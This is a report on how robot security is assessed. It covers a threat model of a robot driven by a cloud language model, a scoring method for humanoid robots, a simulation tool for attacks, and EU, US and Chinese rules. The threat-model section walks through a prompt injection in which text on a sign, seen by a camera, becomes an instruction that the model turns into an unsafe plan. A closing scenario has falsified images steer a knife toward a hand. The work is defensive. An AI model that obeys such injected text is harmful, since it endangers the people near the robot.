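Policy evaluators can state their assumptions about the rest of a robot, but someone still has to check them. Between August 2025 and August 2026, two research teams and a security company published methods that cover the policy and the control stack together, relying mainly on diagrams, documents and simulation. EU law will soon require manufacturers to design machines to withstand some attacks, but it doesn't specify how to test whether they can.

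### A threat model from instruction to motor

In the data-flow diagram that Nagaraja and colleagues published in April 2026, the server between the robot and its cloud model runs five programs that receive the user's task, turn camera images into written descriptions, assemble the prompt, communicate with the model and convert the model's plan into robot commands.

The analysis applied STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats, at each of the six points where data crosses a boundary. STRIDE covers false identities, tampering, deniable actions, leaks, blocked services and unauthorised privileges. The analysis sorted the threats into three categories, and threats from all three can occur on the wireless link to the robot.

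| Category | What the attacker exploits | Example on the wireless link |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cyber threats | Networks, accounts and computers | Someone alters a command on its way to the robot |
| Adversarial threats | Weaknesses in trained perception models | Altered sensor data makes the vision program misidentify an object |
| Conversational threats | The language model's tendency to follow text | Words on a sign reach the model through the robot's camera |

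One of their attack paths starts with a sign in front of a fixed camera that overlooks the robot's workspace:

1. The camera sends the server an image that includes the attacker's text.
2. The vision program includes the text in its description of the scene.
3. The server adds this description to the prompt and sends it to the cloud model.
4. The model treats the text as an instruction and returns an unsafe plan.
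5. The server checks the plan's format but not its safety, and sends the commands to the robot.
6. The robot's controller drives the motors.

An attacker who replaces the camera's video stream could insert the same text without entering the building. The text may also affect later tasks if the server saves it in memory.

Nagaraja and colleagues base each path on at least one published attack, but didn't try any of the paths on a robot. They conclude that nothing between the user and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. This is true of their diagram, but a real robot may have such a check. They also treat the robot as a single process, so they don't analyse its motor controllers, or the firmware on them, in detail.

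None of the components in the diagram keeps tamper-evident logs, so after an accident, investigators couldn't tell whether the cause was the operator's instruction, the model's plan, a false sensor reading or an altered message.

### A security score for humanoids

In August 2025, Surve and colleagues published RISK-MAP, a scoring method that covers 39 attacks and 35 defences. It includes attacks on learned policies, such as backdoors, in the same calculation as altered firmware and forged messages.

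Each attack i has a severity ωᵢ, which is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks that don't apply to the robot count as zero. For each defence j, γᵢⱼ is how well it can stop the attack and μⱼ is how fully the robot implements it. The combined coverage of an attack is

κᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − γᵢⱼμⱼ),

and the robot's score is

100 × Σωᵢκᵢ / Σωᵢ.

Suppose a robot faces only two attacks. The first, forged commands, has a severity of 0.64, and the robot has two defences against it. One is 75% effective but only half implemented, and the other is 50% effective and fully implemented, so their combined coverage is 1 − (1 − 0.375)(1 − 0.5), or about 0.69. The second attack, through a debug port, has a severity of 0.16, and the robot has no defence against it. The robot scores 55%, even though anyone who reaches the port can get in.

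Surve and colleagues applied the method to Agility's Digit, Unitree's G1 EDU and SoftBank's Pepper.

| Robot | Score | Strongest area | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 79.5% ± 3.2% | Decision-making | Policies that exploit flaws in their training goals; interference with timing |
| G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1% | Application software | Unauthorised access to software interfaces; tampering with running software; attacks on models |
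| Pepper | 39.9% ± 2.8% | Application software | Replayed messages; denial of service; buffer manipulation |

They worked from datasheets and other public documents and didn't attack the robots. To get the error ranges, they recalculated the scores 1,000 times with the inputs varied by up to 25%. The recalculation shows how sensitive the scores are to small errors, but it can't reveal a flaw that the documents don't mention. Makris and Finisterre published the UniPwn attack on the G1 about a month later.

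The formula also assumes that defences work independently. If both defences against forged commands run on the same computer, an attacker with root access could disable them together, and coverage would fall from 0.69 to 0. Surve and colleagues separately estimate how an attack on one layer could spread to another. For all three robots, the riskiest paths mostly went from sensing to data processing, or from data processing to decision-making.

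They advise against using the scores to rank very different robots, because a simpler robot may score higher just by having fewer parts to attack. The method is more useful for finding where a particular robot lacks defences, so that engineers can test those places on the robot itself.

### Simulated attacks released after DEF CON

On August 9, VicOne (2026) released a free extension for Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. Developers load a model of their own robot and its task, run prepared attack scenarios, and observe whether the robot strays from its task or exceeds its operating limits. They can repeat the tests whenever they change the policy or other software.

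VicOne based the extension partly on a contest it ran at the DEF CON hacker conference, with challenges on AI models, perception, cloud services, robot communications and embedded systems. Sixteen teams produced 25 solutions. The only core challenge that nobody solved involved firmware and cryptography. These results don't show how often real robots are vulnerable, because the organisers designed the challenges for people to solve.

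The conference activities included two small physical robots, Reachy Mini and LeKiwi, according to The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026). The extension runs only in simulation, so it can show what a robot might do after an attacker hijacks its commands, but not whether the attacker could get into the real robot.

It is also unclear how much of the stack the free version covers. VicOne says it is using the contest to refine scenarios with hijacked commands, poisoned policies and exploited interfaces. But the only attacks in its list of the extension's uses are misleading images, malicious inputs and sensor manipulation against a vision-language model, and these mostly test the policy's inputs.

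VicOne sells a fuller version of the product, and its announcement gives no results for any manufacturer's robot. The idea is still useful because developers can cheaply simulate combinations of attacks that would be dangerous to try near a person.

### EU duties and their dates

The EU has several laws that bear on robot security, and most of the new duties had not yet started in December 2026.

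| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Change of date |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | In force since September 11, 2026 | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | Start in December 2027 | None |
| Machinery Regulation: main requirements | Start on January 20, 2027 | Corrected from January 14, 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Start on August 2, 2028 | Postponed from August 2, 2027 |
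| AI requirements for machinery | Due to apply by August 2, 2028 | Replace most of the AI Act's direct rules for machinery |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software, including many robots, but excludes medical devices and products made exclusively for defence. According to the European Commission's guide to the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month.

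A flaw counts as actively exploited when a malicious person has used it without the owner's permission. A researcher who takes over their own robot doesn't trigger the duty to report. Even if the duty had applied in March 2026, tokay0's tests alone would not have required SharkNinja to report the vacuum flaw.

Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027 (Heaton, 2026, *The EU clock that starts on Friday*). Manufacturers will then have to protect products from unauthorised access and sell them without known exploitable flaws. They must consider how an attack could affect users' health and safety, but the Act doesn't prescribe a test of whether a robot's emergency stop works during an attack.

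Robots with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth may have to meet security rules under the Radio Equipment Directive, which have applied since August 2025. These rules aim to prevent harm to networks, loss of personal data and fraud, not injuries from a moving robot.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation addresses attacks and injuries in one law. Until it applies in January 2027, manufacturers follow the 2006 Machinery Directive, which requires control systems to withstand outside influences but doesn't explicitly mention attackers. Several requirements in the new regulation, published on EUR-Lex, concern weaknesses described earlier.

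| Requirement | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not create a hazard | Takeover through an open port or a wireless link |
| Safety-critical software and data need protection against intentional corruption | Altered firmware or joint limits |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration | Tampering that leaves no trace |
| A failed or faulty wireless connection must not create a hazard | Jamming of an operator's link |
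| Using one control position must block the others, except for stop controls | A second operator session that nobody notices |
| Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine | A remote restart after an emergency shutdown |

Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. This rule comes closer than anything in the Cyber Resilience Act to requiring evidence that an attack can't defeat a safety function. The manufacturer must do a risk assessment and design the machine accordingly.

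The requirement leaves room for judgement. It applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer only has to get as close to it as possible. Now that UniPwn has been published, a manufacturer could hardly call an attack like it unforeseeable, but might still argue that a new attack combining several small flaws was.

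The regulation also requires a result without setting a test for it. One manufacturer could take over its robot's main computer and check whether the brakes still work, while another could rely on a design review and a separate brake test. The requirements themselves don't specify which is enough.

### Whether EU law covers learned policies

The Machinery Regulation has extra requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct them to keep them safe. The rules could apply to a learned policy, but the regulation's list of definitions for its safety requirements doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy whose weights stay fixed after sale.

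Manufacturers need an outside assessment if self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. RedVLA's guard, which predicts danger and stops the robot, could need this assessment if it counts as self-evolving. A policy that only picks up cups would not need it, because it performs no safety function, although it could also hurt someone.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added direct requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 (also on EUR-Lex) removed most of them to avoid overlap. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it.

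Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections missing from the law. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why.

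EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full, so the gap is smaller than "limbo" suggests. For self-evolving systems, these requirements include recording data on software-based safety decisions and keeping it for a year. But the regulation requires this record only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance to a national authority, and it gives the forklift driver no right to see the data.

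The new requirements may also miss many learned policies. They will cover AI that counts as high-risk, either as a safety component or as a product in its own right. The amended definition of a safety component includes parts meant to reduce risks and parts whose failure endangers people. A policy that moves a heavy arm seems to meet the second condition. However, the law firm Steptoe says the definition excludes AI used solely for functions unrelated to safety, such as automation or convenience. A manufacturer might describe its policy that way.

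A learned policy that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product also requires an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation's list of products that need special assessment includes saws, presses and certain safety systems, but not robots as a category. A robot with a conventional safety controller and a learned policy for its tasks could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules.

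### Industrial standards, China and the United States

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, addresses cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. It covers the robot and the installation around it, so an assessor can consider the arm, its tool and the fence together. It doesn't apply to home or surgical robots and doesn't prescribe a red-teaming test for learned policies.

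IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, divides equipment into zones and controls the connections between them. It calls for separating safety-related equipment from other equipment, which would address the shared network that exposed the safety controller on older MiR robots. Its security levels range from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with large resources. They don't cover how a robot's learned policy behaves after an attacker gets into the system.

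China's GB/T 45502-2025 covers information security for service robots. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so manufacturers don't have to follow it unless another rule or a contract requires it. Because its subject is information security, compliance alone would not show that a robot's brakes work during an attack or that its policy is safe.

In the United States, the rules depend partly on what the robot does and where the manufacturer sells it. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of connected medical devices, which can include surgical robots, to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling security flaws and a list of software components. Makers must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA could ask how an attack would affect the robot's movements, but the law doesn't specify a test of the device's security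 and its learned policy together.

California has required reasonable security features on connected devices since 2020. A device that allows logins from outside its local network can satisfy the rule by having its own unique password or by making users change the password at first use. This would discourage the default passwords found on some robots, but the rule doesn't address how a robot's learned policy behaves.

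### Compliance without a joint test

Suppose a manufacturer sells a factory arm with a VLA policy in September 2028, when all the EU duties in the table should apply. A security team finds no known exploitable flaws in the network, a safety team confirms that the arm stays below its speed and force limits, and a policy team finds that it avoids people while holding a knife. The manufacturer records these results in its risk assessment and complies with ISO 10218 and IEC 62443.

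An attacker then uses a new flaw to take over the main computer and removes a worker's hand from the camera images. The policy moves the knife towards the hand, slowly and gently enough to stay within the safety controller's limits. The policy team had tested only with unaltered images, the safety team had tested with a blunt tool, and the security team had stopped testing once it was satisfied that nobody could get in.

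After the accident, a court might decide that the manufacturer should have foreseen the attack. But no rule described here specifically required the test that could have revealed the danger.

In such a test, evaluators would start with control of the main computer, even if they had not found a way to break into it. They would run the policy with hazardous tools and a dummy hand, falsify its images and commands, and measure the arm's actual movement with separate instruments. The Commission could include a test like this in the AI requirements it must write for machinery by August 2028. Until then, a buyer can ask for one in the purchase contract.
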